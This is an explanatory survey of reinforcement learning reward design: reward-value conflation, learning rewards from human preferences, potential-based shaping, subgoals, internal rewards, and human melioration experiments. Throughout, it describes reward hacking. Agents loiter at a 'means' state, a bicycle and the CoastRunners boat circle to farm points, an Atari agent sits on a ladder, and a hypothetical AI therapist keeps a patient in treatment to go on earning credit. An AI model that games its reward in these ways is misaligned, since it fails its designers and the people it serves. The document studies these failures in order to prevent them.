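Marklund and colleagues also explain the theorem geometrically. In the long run, each policy spends some share of its steps in each of the three states. These shares add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle, where each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. They draw the common state at the bottom left, the means at the bottom right and the end at the top.

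An agent that always stays in the common state is at one bottom corner, and one that always stays at the means is at the other. With ε = 1/98, an agent that always moves has shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent, so its point is near the bottom left corner, 1 percent of the way up. Every other policy lies on or inside the very flat triangle formed by these three points. No policy gets near the top corner, because the agent can't visit the end often.

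A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's share times its reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the picture, and the best policy is the point of the flat triangle farthest in that direction. Unless there is a tie, that point is one of the triangle's corners.

With M = 200, the true reward points about a quarter of a degree left of vertical, and the farthest point in that direction is the policy that always moves. This remains true until the direction turns past the line perpendicular to the triangle's long upper edge, which is half a degree right of vertical. After that, the farthest point is the bottom right corner, where the agent stays at the means. The value function points 59 degrees to the right, so mixing in a little of it is enough to turn the direction by the required three quarters of a degree. As the rewards become less accurate, the policy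 that is best under them jumps from the highest possible true average reward to the lowest, with no gradual decline.

### How far three states generalize

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this error. Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but give rewards well below average.

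Changing the three-state problem shows why both conditions matter. If the agent always left the common state on its first attempt, a cycle would take 3 steps, and the means would need a credit of more than 100 points, half of M, to keep the agent there. If the agent couldn't stay at the means, no credit would keep it there, because every visit would lead to the end. If the means gave a high true reward, staying there would do little harm.

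The paper's hypothetical example outside games is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the therapist's reward function gives credit for each short period of resistance, the therapist can collect that credit for as long as the patient keeps coming. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist may earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. According to the paper, a well-intentioned provider would notice this and fix it, but the therapist might then settle on a different means.

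This example is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state problem and left a general theorem to future work. They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Infanger's slides give an informal version of the theorem that seems to apply to any environment with sparse rewards and means that are easy to return to, which is more than the proof supports. Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments on trained agents to test how often the two conditions hold or how much damage results.

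### Learning rewards from people's choices

Even if a designer doesn't write a reward for the means by hand, a system can learn one from people's choices, which is how many systems learn their reward functions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularized the usual method. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

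In this method, a neural network assigns a reward $\hat r$ to each step. The method assumes that a person chooses clip A over clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{A} \hat r - \sum_{B} \hat r\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where each sum covers the steps of one clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if A's total is 1 point higher, it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the choices people made, and the agent learns to maximize those rewards.

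The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, but people often judge it by what they expect to happen next. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes winning more likely. The formula has no separate term for this expectation, so the learned reward function may give points for capturing queens.

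Marklund and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. Suppose every comparison shows two one-step clips that start in the same state, and people judge each clip by adding its reward to the value of the state where it ends. The starting state's reward cancels out, so only the values of the two final states affect the choice. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

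In the three-state problem, this gives learned rewards of 0 for the common state, 195 for the means and 198 for the end. Under these rewards, staying at the means earns 195 points per step, while cycling earns 3.9. With ε = 1/98, the agent stays at the means for any M above about 1.01, so almost any end worth pursuing is enough to cause the failure. The proof covers only single-step clips. For longer clips, Marklund and colleagues say the learned reward will be some mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment follows, but they don't prove this.

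### The agent on the ladder

Their main real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games using choices between clips together with recordings of an expert player. They hid the end of each game from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode. (Lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), titled *Reward Learning*, attribute the ladder case to Christiano and colleagues, but it was Ibarz and colleagues who added this game.)

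Marklund and colleagues took a learned reward function from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward function continued to be updated. Its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. A video shows the agent staying at the top of a ladder instead of continuing through the game. The predicted reward is high when the agent climbs the ladder, which the researchers take as a sign that the reward function conflates reward with value.

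The case does show an agent stuck at a means, but it is weak evidence that human foresight was responsible. In most of the experiments, a program chose between the clips by comparing their game scores, without anticipating anything, and the frozen reward functions appear to come from these runs. Ibarz and colleagues suggest a different cause. The reward functions matched the true rewards only roughly over short intervals, and agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. Some runs also included automatic labels that preferred the expert's clips to the early agent's, which could have given credit to places the expert was only passing through.

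The runs with human annotators are better evidence, though there was only one per game. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But in Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this created "reward pits" where agents repeated useless behavior.

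Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward function only when the researchers froze it. If people kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark the bad behavior as worse once it became common, and the reward function changed to match. This worked in Atari games, where an agent can waste thousands of games before anyone corrects it.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

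Another approach is to include people's expectations in the model of how they choose. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model people as judging each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the clip's rewards $r$ plus a value $V$ for its last state. A forecast that ends in a value estimate is scored the same way. The algorithm learns both $r$ and $V$ from people's choices. The agent then maximizes $r$ and ignores $V$, which represents what the person expects to happen after the clip ends. Those expectations don't have to be correct.

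In the three-state problem, choices can separate the two. Suppose one clip goes from the means straight to the end, while another waits at the means for an extra step. Both finish at the end, so the end's value cancels out. The second clip has one more reward of −1, so the person prefers the first with a probability of 73 percent, which shows that time at the means carries a negative reward. Comparing a step from the means to the end with a step that stays at the means shows the difference between the two states' values, 2.99 points.

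Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works under two assumptions. First, some reward function describes what the person wants over an unlimited future. Second, the person chooses between clips by imagining how each would continue and comparing the resulting futures. Some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ then explains the choices, and in every such pair, $r$ correctly describes what the person wants.

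The second assumption also requires that, in the future the person imagines, the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended. A person who believes that one of the clips ends in a trap violates this assumption, because the trap would permanently change those shares. The proof therefore doesn't cover choices that involve a trap, which are among the most important for a continuing agent.

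To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so also placed a high value on the other corners. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. By comparison, Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 labels for a whole Atari game.

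The grid experiment was deliberately difficult because it left out pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Using only such pairs made learning faster, especially when the values were large compared with the rewards. But the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't show that real people choose that way.

The model tolerates one kind of error about how people choose. If people judge only the rewards in the clip, it can still recover the right reward function by setting every value to zero. The standard method generally fails if people also take later rewards into account. If people instead judge how good each action was compared with the best one available, both methods recover the right rewards when people's beliefs about the environment are correct, but neither is guaranteed to when those beliefs are wrong.

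## When stand-in goals do no harm

Designers keep rewarding steps toward a goal because agents often reach the goal itself too rarely to learn from it. If a task gives 1 point for success and nothing otherwise, an agent that has never succeeded can't tell which actions bring it closer. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, practitioners often replace such a reward with a more frequent one, which experts typically find by trial and error. Much of the danger comes from replacement rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly without getting closer to the goal.

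### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal 1,000 meters away. They used shaping, a method from animal training in which the trainer rewards behavior that comes closer and closer to what they want. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

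In a simplified version of the reward, the agent earns 1 point for each meter it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters around the starting point, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 meters, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points in total. The circling bicycle passes that total during its seventeenth lap, after a little over 3 kilometers, and can keep earning points.

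OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

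DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. The targets were part of the game's scoring, whereas the bicycle's designers added their reward on purpose. In both cases, the agent could return to where it had been and earn the same points again.

### Paying for the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell published a correction in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the negative of its distance from the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives a bonus in addition to its ordinary reward:

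$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Over $n$ steps, every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope:

$$\bigl(\Phi(S_1)-\Phi(S_0)\bigr) + \bigl(\Phi(S_2)-\Phi(S_1)\bigr) + \dots + \bigl(\Phi(S_n)-\Phi(S_{n-1})\bigr) = \Phi(S_n)-\Phi(S_0)$$

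A loop ends where it began, so its total bonus is zero. The bicycle gains 60 points on one side of the circle and loses 60 on the other.

With discounting, the same cancellation gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n \Phi(S_n) - \Phi(S_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the total bonus is $-\Phi(S_0)$. This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) use this sum to explain why potentials do not bias an agent's choices.

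With discounting, a single loop is no longer exactly neutral. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bicycle that stands still 1,000 meters from the goal has a potential of −1,000 and earns $-990 + 1{,}000 = 10$ points per step. Standing still forever earns $10/(1-0.99) = 1{,}000$ discounted points, the same total as the bonus for riding to the goal, so the bonus doesn't favor standing still. In an episodic task, the final state needs a potential of zero, because otherwise the term $\gamma^n \Phi(S_n)$ is left over when the episode stops and depends on how the agent got there.

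For a continuing agent judged by average reward, the designer should use the undiscounted bonus. Its average over $n$ steps is

$$\frac{\Phi(S_n) - \Phi(S_0)}{n}$$

If all potentials lie between 0 and 100, the undiscounted bonus changes the average reward by at most 0.01 points per step after 10,000 steps, and this effect goes to zero as $n$ grows. The discounted bonus, however, has a long-run average of $-(1-\gamma)$ times the average potential. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays at a potential of 100 therefore earns 1 point per step less than one that stays at zero. An agent maximizing average reward would have a reason to avoid the high-potential states the designer meant to encourage.

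The potentials also have to be bounded. If a designer defined the boat's potential as the number of targets it has ever hit, each hit would raise the potential by 1. The count has no upper limit, so without discounting, the average bonus would equal the boat's rate of hitting targets, and the boat would circle in the lagoon as before.

### The same numbers as rewards and as potentials

In the three-state example, an agent that earned 10 points per step for being at the means stayed there forever. If the designer makes those 10 points a potential instead, the agent receives them once on arrival, earns no bonus for waiting, and loses the 10 points when it leaves.

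Even the state values that caused harm as rewards are harmless as potentials. If the potentials are 195 for the means and 198 for the end, with no discounting, moving from the means to the end earns a total of $-1 + 198 - 195 = 2$ points, while staying earns −1. An agent that looks only one step ahead now moves on. Correct state values are therefore about the best potentials a designer could choose, but a designer who already knew them would have little need for an agent to learn the task.

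The guarantee assumes that the agent counts all its future rewards. Potentials can help or harm an agent that looks only $H$ steps ahead. Its total bonus is $\gamma^H\Phi(S_H) - \Phi(S_0)$, where $\Phi(S_H)$ acts just like a value estimate at the end of a forecast. In the original work-or-indulge problem, an agent with a look-ahead of 4 and no discounting gets 4 points for working and 2 for indulging. If every state after indulging has a potential of 3 and all others have zero, indulging rises to 5 points and the agent enters the trap. If the potential after indulging is −10 instead, even an agent with a look-ahead of 1 stays out.

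A learning agent is affected in a similar way until it has enough experience. Lo and colleagues show that in small problems, where the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, using a potential is equivalent to starting the estimates at that potential. Experience can correct bad starting estimates, but only if the agent keeps trying the actions that those estimates make look poor.

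### Subgoals inside a planner

A planner can also use a stand-in goal to shorten its calculations. It can predict the result of a whole stretch of a trip, such as walking to the door, and treat that stretch as a single action instead of predicting every step. The stretch is called an option, which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it. Designers often obtain options by giving the agent a subtask, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest route.

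Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a subtask should count the original task's rewards on the way. If the option stops after $K$ steps, its score is

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}R_K + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)$$

where $z(S_K)$ is a value for the place where it stops. This value is the agent's current estimate of the state's value plus a bonus for reaching the subgoal. Without the bonus, the subtask would be practically the same as the main task and would add nothing new. A shortest-route subtask instead subtracts 1 point for every step until the agent arrives, whatever the steps really cost.

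The researchers compared the two kinds of subtask in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent started in one room and received 1 point for reaching the goal in the other, which ended the episode. Part of the first room was a field where the agent lost 1 point per step. The discount factor was 0.99. The shortest route to the hallway crossed the field, but the option learned from the reward-respecting subtask took the agent around it, as did the best policy for the whole task.

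To plan, the agent picked states at random and updated each one's value using the best result from either a single step or an option. It had learned its models of the actions and options from 50,000 random steps. Compared with using single steps alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while adding the shortest-route option made it slower. The shortest-route option increased the predictions per update from four to five, and its route through the field was rarely part of a good plan.

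Even so, the planner eventually found the best policy in every case. It could ignore the option and use single steps, so a poor subgoal wasted computation but did not change the final policy. If an agent had to travel from subgoal to subgoal, a poor subgoal could leave it with a worse policy.

Counting the true reward helps only if the arrival bonus stays in proportion. Sutton and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for this bonus. The agent avoided the field at a weight of 1 but went straight through it at 100, much like an agent that cared only about distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step earlier at a place worth 100 points gains about 1 point, the same as the penalty for a step in the field. At 10, the agent took a route in between, and planning was still faster than with the shortest-route option. At 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

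They then tested four rooms joined by four hallways, where each move went in the intended direction two thirds of the time. The agent had one subtask for each hallway. Reward-respecting options again gave the fastest planning, followed by shortest-route options and then eigenoptions, which come from the layout of the environment and ignore its rewards. Planning with single steps alone was slower than all three at first, but it ended with slightly higher estimated values than every other method. The difference may not mean much, since some of the estimates were higher than any policy could achieve.

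The option-critic, the slowest method in this test, also used the true reward. It adjusts its options to improve the main task directly, without subtasks. It had learned good behavior along the routes it usually took, but its options were poor in much of the rest of the grid, where the planner also needed them. Using the true reward is therefore not enough to make an option useful.

These tasks were all episodic, but the definition of a subtask does not require a final state. When an option stops, the agent stays in its current state and chooses what to do next, and the value of that state represents the reward still to come. The indefinite horizon planner in the work-or-indulge problem lacked this value. If the pleasant state has an accurate value and a modest bonus, the planner can calculate that it is a bad place to stop.

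### Subgoals as advice

Lo and colleagues combine subgoals with potentials in a method called Goal-Space Planning. For each state $s$ and nearby subgoal $g$, the agent learns $r_\gamma(s,g)$, the discounted reward it can expect on the way, and $\Gamma(s,g)$, the probability of arriving, discounted for the time it takes. The agent does not have to predict what the world will look like when it arrives.

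The agent first computes a value $\tilde v(g)$ for each subgoal by planning among the subgoals alone. It then gives every nearby state the value

$$v(s) = \max_g \bigl[r_\gamma(s,g) + \Gamma(s,g)\,\tilde v(g)\bigr]$$

For example, suppose the agent is sure to arrive and there are no rewards on the way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a subgoal worth 50 points and ten steps away contributes 45.2 points, while one worth 60 points and forty steps away contributes 40.1. The state's value is the larger of the two, 45.2. Planning among a few subgoals is quick, and the agent uses the results as potentials while it learns the original task by trial and error. It never has to visit a subgoal.

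The researchers tested Goal-Space Planning in a grid of four rooms and in PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The agent received 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere. In both environments, Sarsa(λ), a standard learning algorithm, learned much faster with Goal-Space Planning added, and its final policies were just as good. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers supplied the subgoals and trained the two predictions before the test began.

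In another test, the agent used the subgoal values in place of its own estimates of what would follow each step. It then learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy in the four rooms, in PinBall and in a version of PinBall without momentum. The same subgoals had helped when the agent used their values as potentials.

Using the straight-line distance from the goal as a potential, which ignores obstacles, sped up learning in PinBall, but less than the subgoal values did. Random potentials between −100 and 0 slowed learning down. By the telescoping proof, neither changes the best policy, so the differences come from how the agent explores and learns.

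The guarantee was even less useful when the agent stored its estimates in a neural network. In PinBall, the same potentials that had helped Sarsa(λ) led the network-based algorithm to a poor policy. The bonus was occasionally ten times as large as the ordinary reward. Multiplying it by 0.1 solved the problem, as did limiting it to between −1 and 1. Scaling keeps the guarantee, since a tenth of a potential is still a potential, but limiting the bonus loses it because the bonuses no longer cancel out.

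The method still worked when the two predictions were off by as much as 20 percent in some states. After only two passes through the training data, however, they were inaccurate enough to push the agent toward a poor policy. After four passes, the agent's policy reached the goal ten times as quickly, and further training did not change the final result.

The placement of the subgoals mattered more when the environment changed. In another test with four rooms, the agent already knew the shorter of two routes to the goal. The researchers then put a lava pool on that route. Each step in the lava lost the agent 20 points, compared with 1 point elsewhere. Across 200 runs, the agent switched to the other route fastest when that route had subgoals. It switched more slowly when the only subgoals were on the old route or away from both.

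Before the lava appeared, placing subgoals only on the longer route had the opposite effect. An agent learning the task from scratch settled on that route and stayed with it, even though taking the shorter one remained the best policy. It did not explore enough to correct the initial bias.

### When a different goal helps the designer

Potentials leave the best policy unchanged, which would be enough if the agent could find it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that an agent with limited abilities often should have a different goal from its designer. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent maximizes. The designer chooses the internal reward that leads this particular agent to earn the most objective reward.

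The first experiment was a continuing task. A simulated bird moved around a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible in the long run.

The bird learned how its actions affected the world and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions it needed a look-ahead of 8 to foresee a meal. With a shorter look-ahead and a reward only for eating, it wandered at random whenever the worm was too far away. The researchers therefore added an internal reward of

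$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

multiplied by a weight, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately gives zero, and repeating it after ten steps gives 0.9. This encourages the bird to search systematically.

For each look-ahead from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights on eating and novelty that produced the most worms. They tested the best weights for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. The internal reward made no difference with a look-ahead of 0, where the bird acted at random whatever its goal, or with a look-ahead of 8 or more, where it could plan perfectly. With a look-ahead of 1 to 7 it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of look-ahead.

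Three more experiments gave the bird unlimited look-ahead but a faulty model of its world. In the first, the bird could see the worm only when they were in the same square, and it couldn't remember where it had looked. In the second, two squares of a dark room looked identical. In the third, a large fan blew the bird away from the worm in a way its model could not represent. In the last two, the internal reward included a penalty for going where the bird's predictions were often wrong and a bonus for trying actions it had seldom taken. The table shows the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

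| Problem | Random actions | Reward only for eating | Best internal reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The comparison agent in the first row remembered where it had looked. For the dark room, the comparison agent was the best one that avoided the room altogether, and for the fan it was the best possible agent.

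With the hidden worm, the bird that shared its designer's goal did far worse than one that acted at random. In the dark room, it kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The internal reward made the bird take the long way around. The weights found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, producing 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, so they were not specific to one environment.

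None of these internal rewards is a change in potential. The bird can keep collecting the novelty reward forever, just as the boat kept collecting targets. The novelty reward does little harm here because the researchers chose its weight by running the bird and counting worms, and would have rejected any weight that led it to explore instead of eating. Choosing a weight this way requires a simulator or some other way to run the agent many times, which is a serious limitation for an agent that cannot be reset. In the first experiment, each run in the search for the best weights lasted 10,000 steps, so the researchers would have missed any loss that began later.

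Their final experiment used Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links and a motor only at the joint between them. The arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The best internal reward was about $h - 0.1$ per step, where $h$ is the height of the tip, ranging from −1 to 1. This reward sped up learning at every setting except the one where the agent's value estimates were too coarse to use the height.

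But the arm receives this reward for being in a state. The line is at a height of 0.5, and crossing it ends the episode. If the arm could hold its tip just below the line, it would receive nearly 0.4 points per step for as long as it stayed there, so the best policy under the internal reward could be never to finish. The agent evidently did not learn to do this, perhaps because the position is hard to hold with only one motor, at the middle joint. A designer who gave Acrobot a second motor or a better learning algorithm would need to check the internal reward again, even if the task stayed the same.

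## Experiments in which people choose what pays now

A program with a short look-ahead takes the option with the largest immediate reward because its designer cut the forecast off. People can look as far ahead as they like, yet in some laboratory tasks most of them also choose the larger immediate reward. In these tasks, volunteers choose repeatedly between two buttons. One always gives a larger immediate reward, but each press of it lowers the later rewards from both. This damage wears off if the person stops pressing that button, unlike the damage in the work-or-indulge problem.

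### A payoff schedule with numbers

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied a habit called melioration, which means choosing whichever option currently gives the higher return and ignoring how the choice affects later returns. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, tested it with a "money machine" on a computer screen. Pressing the left or right arrow key released a coin. In one version, the value of the next coin in cents was

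$$\text{right: } 1.2 - 0.6r \qquad\qquad \text{left: } 0.9 - 0.6r$$

where $r$ is the share of right presses among the last ten.

| Right presses in the last ten | Next right coin | Next left coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The right coin is worth 0.3 cents more in every row. But a person who always presses right soon gets 0.6 cents a coin, while one who always presses left gets 0.9. Over 400 coins, that is $2.40 for pressing right and $3.60 for pressing left.

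Each press of the right button gains 0.3 cents now but takes 0.06 cents off each of the next ten coins, for a net loss of 0.3 cents. A person who looks ahead six choices, counting the present one, would be indifferent between the buttons, and only someone who looks ahead seven or more would prefer the left.

Experience can also mislead. Someone who has always pressed left and now switches to the right gets 1.2, 1.14 and 1.08 cents for the first three presses, and stays ahead for ten. After eleven presses the total is 9.9 cents, the same as pressing left would have paid, and from then on the person falls behind. Switching back is discouraging because the first left press pays only 0.3 cents, and the person needs eleven presses to catch up with someone who kept pressing right.

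In other schedules, neither option always gives the higher return. Herrnstein and colleagues give the example of someone who gets free hamburgers, which stay equally enjoyable, and free caviar, which becomes dull if eaten often. A meliorating eater chooses caviar until it is no more enjoyable than hamburger, but the best policy is to ration it. In *Rational Choice Theory*, Herrnstein (1990) argued that choices generally settle where the average returns from all the options in use are equal, which in some environments is far from the best mixture.

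### How people chose

In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues summarize, 17 people chose repeatedly between two keys. Each choice paid two cents, and only the wait before the next choice varied. One key's wait was always two seconds shorter than the other's, but both waits grew as that key's share of the last ten presses rose. After 100 practice choices, people had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. Always pressing the quicker key would earn 67 percent of the maximum. Nobody found the best policy, and all but one person pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one. More than 40 percent pressed it at least nine times in ten.

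The 1993 paper reports five further experiments with 224 volunteers, many of them students, who typically earned about $10 for a session of up to an hour. Its melioration index is 1 for people who choose exactly as melioration predicts. In the schedules where one option always pays more immediately, the index is 0 for people who follow the best policy.

People did fairly well on the schedule in the table. In the second half of the session, 20 people pressed right on about 30 percent of choices, for an index of 0.31. A steady 30 percent would earn about 0.81 cents a coin, or 90 percent of the maximum. Another 24 people faced the same conflict with waits instead of coin values, and their index was 0.78. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that the indexes differed partly because the screen showed a coin's value as a number, whereas people had to judge the length of a wait themselves.

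People also did worse when the effect of each choice was spread over a longer period. In a 64-person experiment with waits, the index among those earning coins was 0.46 when only the last three choices mattered and 0.85 when the last ten did, and ten choices took less than a minute. In another 64-person experiment with a different schedule of coin values, raising the number of choices that mattered from 6 to 20 had a similar effect, although people stayed closer to the best policy in both conditions.

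In *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, Tunney and Shanks (2002) ran four experiments that varied the kind of payoff. People chose well for the long run when payoffs differed in size, but meliorated when payoffs differed in probability. This fits the earlier contrast between coins and waits, because people can see a payoff's size from one coin but learn little about a probability from a single success or failure.

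Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, used a schedule with probabilities. Each of 12 students made 800 choices, and each success paid two cents. If $n$ of the last ten choices were of the option that was better in the long run, the chances of success were

$$\text{better in the long run: } \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10} \qquad\qquad \text{better now: } \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10}$$

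Always choosing the first option would have earned an average of $10.67, and always choosing the second, $5.33. The students averaged $7.72. Seven clearly favored the option that was better now, three favored the other, and two favored neither. The group as a whole did not improve significantly over the session, though at least two students did.

### Whether people see the later effect

People might meliorate because they care too much about the present, or because they don't know that their choices change later payoffs. Discounting explains little in the experiments with money, because the volunteers collected their earnings at the end of the session whichever button they pressed. But when the reward was a shorter wait, they benefited immediately, so impatience might explain those results.

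Herrnstein and colleagues tested this by having people lose a cent with every coin in some sessions, so that the goal was to make the coins fall as slowly as possible. The best policy was to keep pressing the quicker key, because this slowed both keys down, and an impatient person would have done the same. But when the last ten choices affected how fast the coins fell, most people chose the slower key, which looked better on each press but required more patience and cost them more in the end. They did slightly better when losing coins than when earning them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience therefore seems to have had a small effect at most.

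Telling people about the effect helped, but less than one might expect. In the last of the five experiments, which used waits, three groups of 12 people received different instructions.

| Instructions | Melioration index in the final third |
|---|---|
| No hint | 0.86 |
| Repeated choices may change the speed of both buttons | 0.73 |
| Which button speeds both up and which slows both down | 0.40 |

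Even with the strongest hint, only three people came close to the best policy, and two still meliorated. People given the weaker hint chose worse with experience. Their index rose from 0.58 in the first two thirds of the session to 0.73 in the last third.

Interviews afterwards give some evidence for both explanations. Nobody in the group without a hint described anything like the best rule, and those who meliorated most consistently explained clearly that they had picked the shorter wait each time, which suggests ignorance. But several people in the other groups stated a reasonable rule even though they had chosen against it on more than a quarter of their final trials. When asked why, some said they hadn't fully believed the instructions or that the results seemed to contradict them. Their doubts are understandable, because a person who had always pressed the quicker key waited six seconds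 each time, but after switching to the other key waited between 6.4 and 8 seconds on each of the next five trials. The waits didn't drop below six seconds until the seventh. The researchers disagreed about which explanation this experiment supports.

#### Showing people the hidden state

If people fail because they can't see how their choices change the situation, showing them the situation should help. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, tested this with the game Farming on Mars. Players repeatedly choose between two robots that produce oxygen. The short-term robot always produces more on the current choice, but both robots' output depends on how often the player has recently chosen the long-term robot.

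Some players saw a row of ten lights showing the current state, which was how many of their recent choices had gone to the long-term robot. These players found the better policy more often than players without lights. Zaval and Gureckis (*The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, 2010) report that the lights helped most when players could use what they had learned in one state to guess what would happen in the next. In a companion paper, Gureckis and Love (*Learning in noise*, 2009) found that making such cues unreliable hurt players more than adding the same amount of noise to the rewards.

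Zaval and Gureckis then varied how many of the ten states looked alike. Each of 192 students made 500 choices with zero, two, five or ten lights. Choosing the long-term robot reduced the immediate payoff by 10 points and added about 7.8 points to each of the next nine payoffs. (The printed formulas give the larger immediate payoff to the long-term robot, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the labels are reversed.) Always choosing the short-term robot would earn 40 points per choice, compared with 100 for always choosing the long-term robot.

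Students with ten lights chose the long-term robot more often than those with two or five. Students with five lights chose no better than chance. In their condition, the active light went around a circle twice as the state improved, so the same light could mean a low payoff or a high one. Students with no lights did better than those with five. They did worse than those with ten, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that misleading cues hurt than that accurate cues help. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers excluded 12 students who had pressed one button more than 95 percent of the time. That rule removes both students who meliorated almost perfectly and students who found the best policy early and followed it.

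In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) found that telling people after each choice what the other option would have paid severely reduced their ability to choose well for the long run. They concluded that this information drew attention to the short-term option's immediate advantage. In the coin schedule, someone pressing left would learn each time that the right key would have paid 0.3 cents more, but not how pressing it would have affected the next ten coins.

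#### What a perfect learner would conclude

Sims and colleagues asked whether their 12 students could have worked out the better policy from what they had seen. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, but only the number of choices of each kind matters, so the sequences reduce to 11 states. A student has to discover how many past choices matter and which sequences are equivalent, and estimate the chance of success for each option in each state. One choice changes the later chances by less than 7 percentage points, which is hard to notice when every outcome is a success or a failure.

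The researchers built a statistical model of a learner with perfect memory. It started with equal probability on every possibility from "no past choices matter" to "the last ten matter", then updated those probabilities using each student's choices and rewards. After 400 choices, the model ranked the best policy last and constant melioration first for about half the students. Even 800 choices did not provide enough data to be certain that ten past choices mattered.

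This is a good reason not to call these students irrational, but it does not show that they learned as well as possible. Sims and colleagues took each student's choices as given and did not ask whether better exploration would have produced clearer evidence. Long runs on each button, for example, would have made the difference easier to see. The conclusion also depends on the model's starting assumptions.

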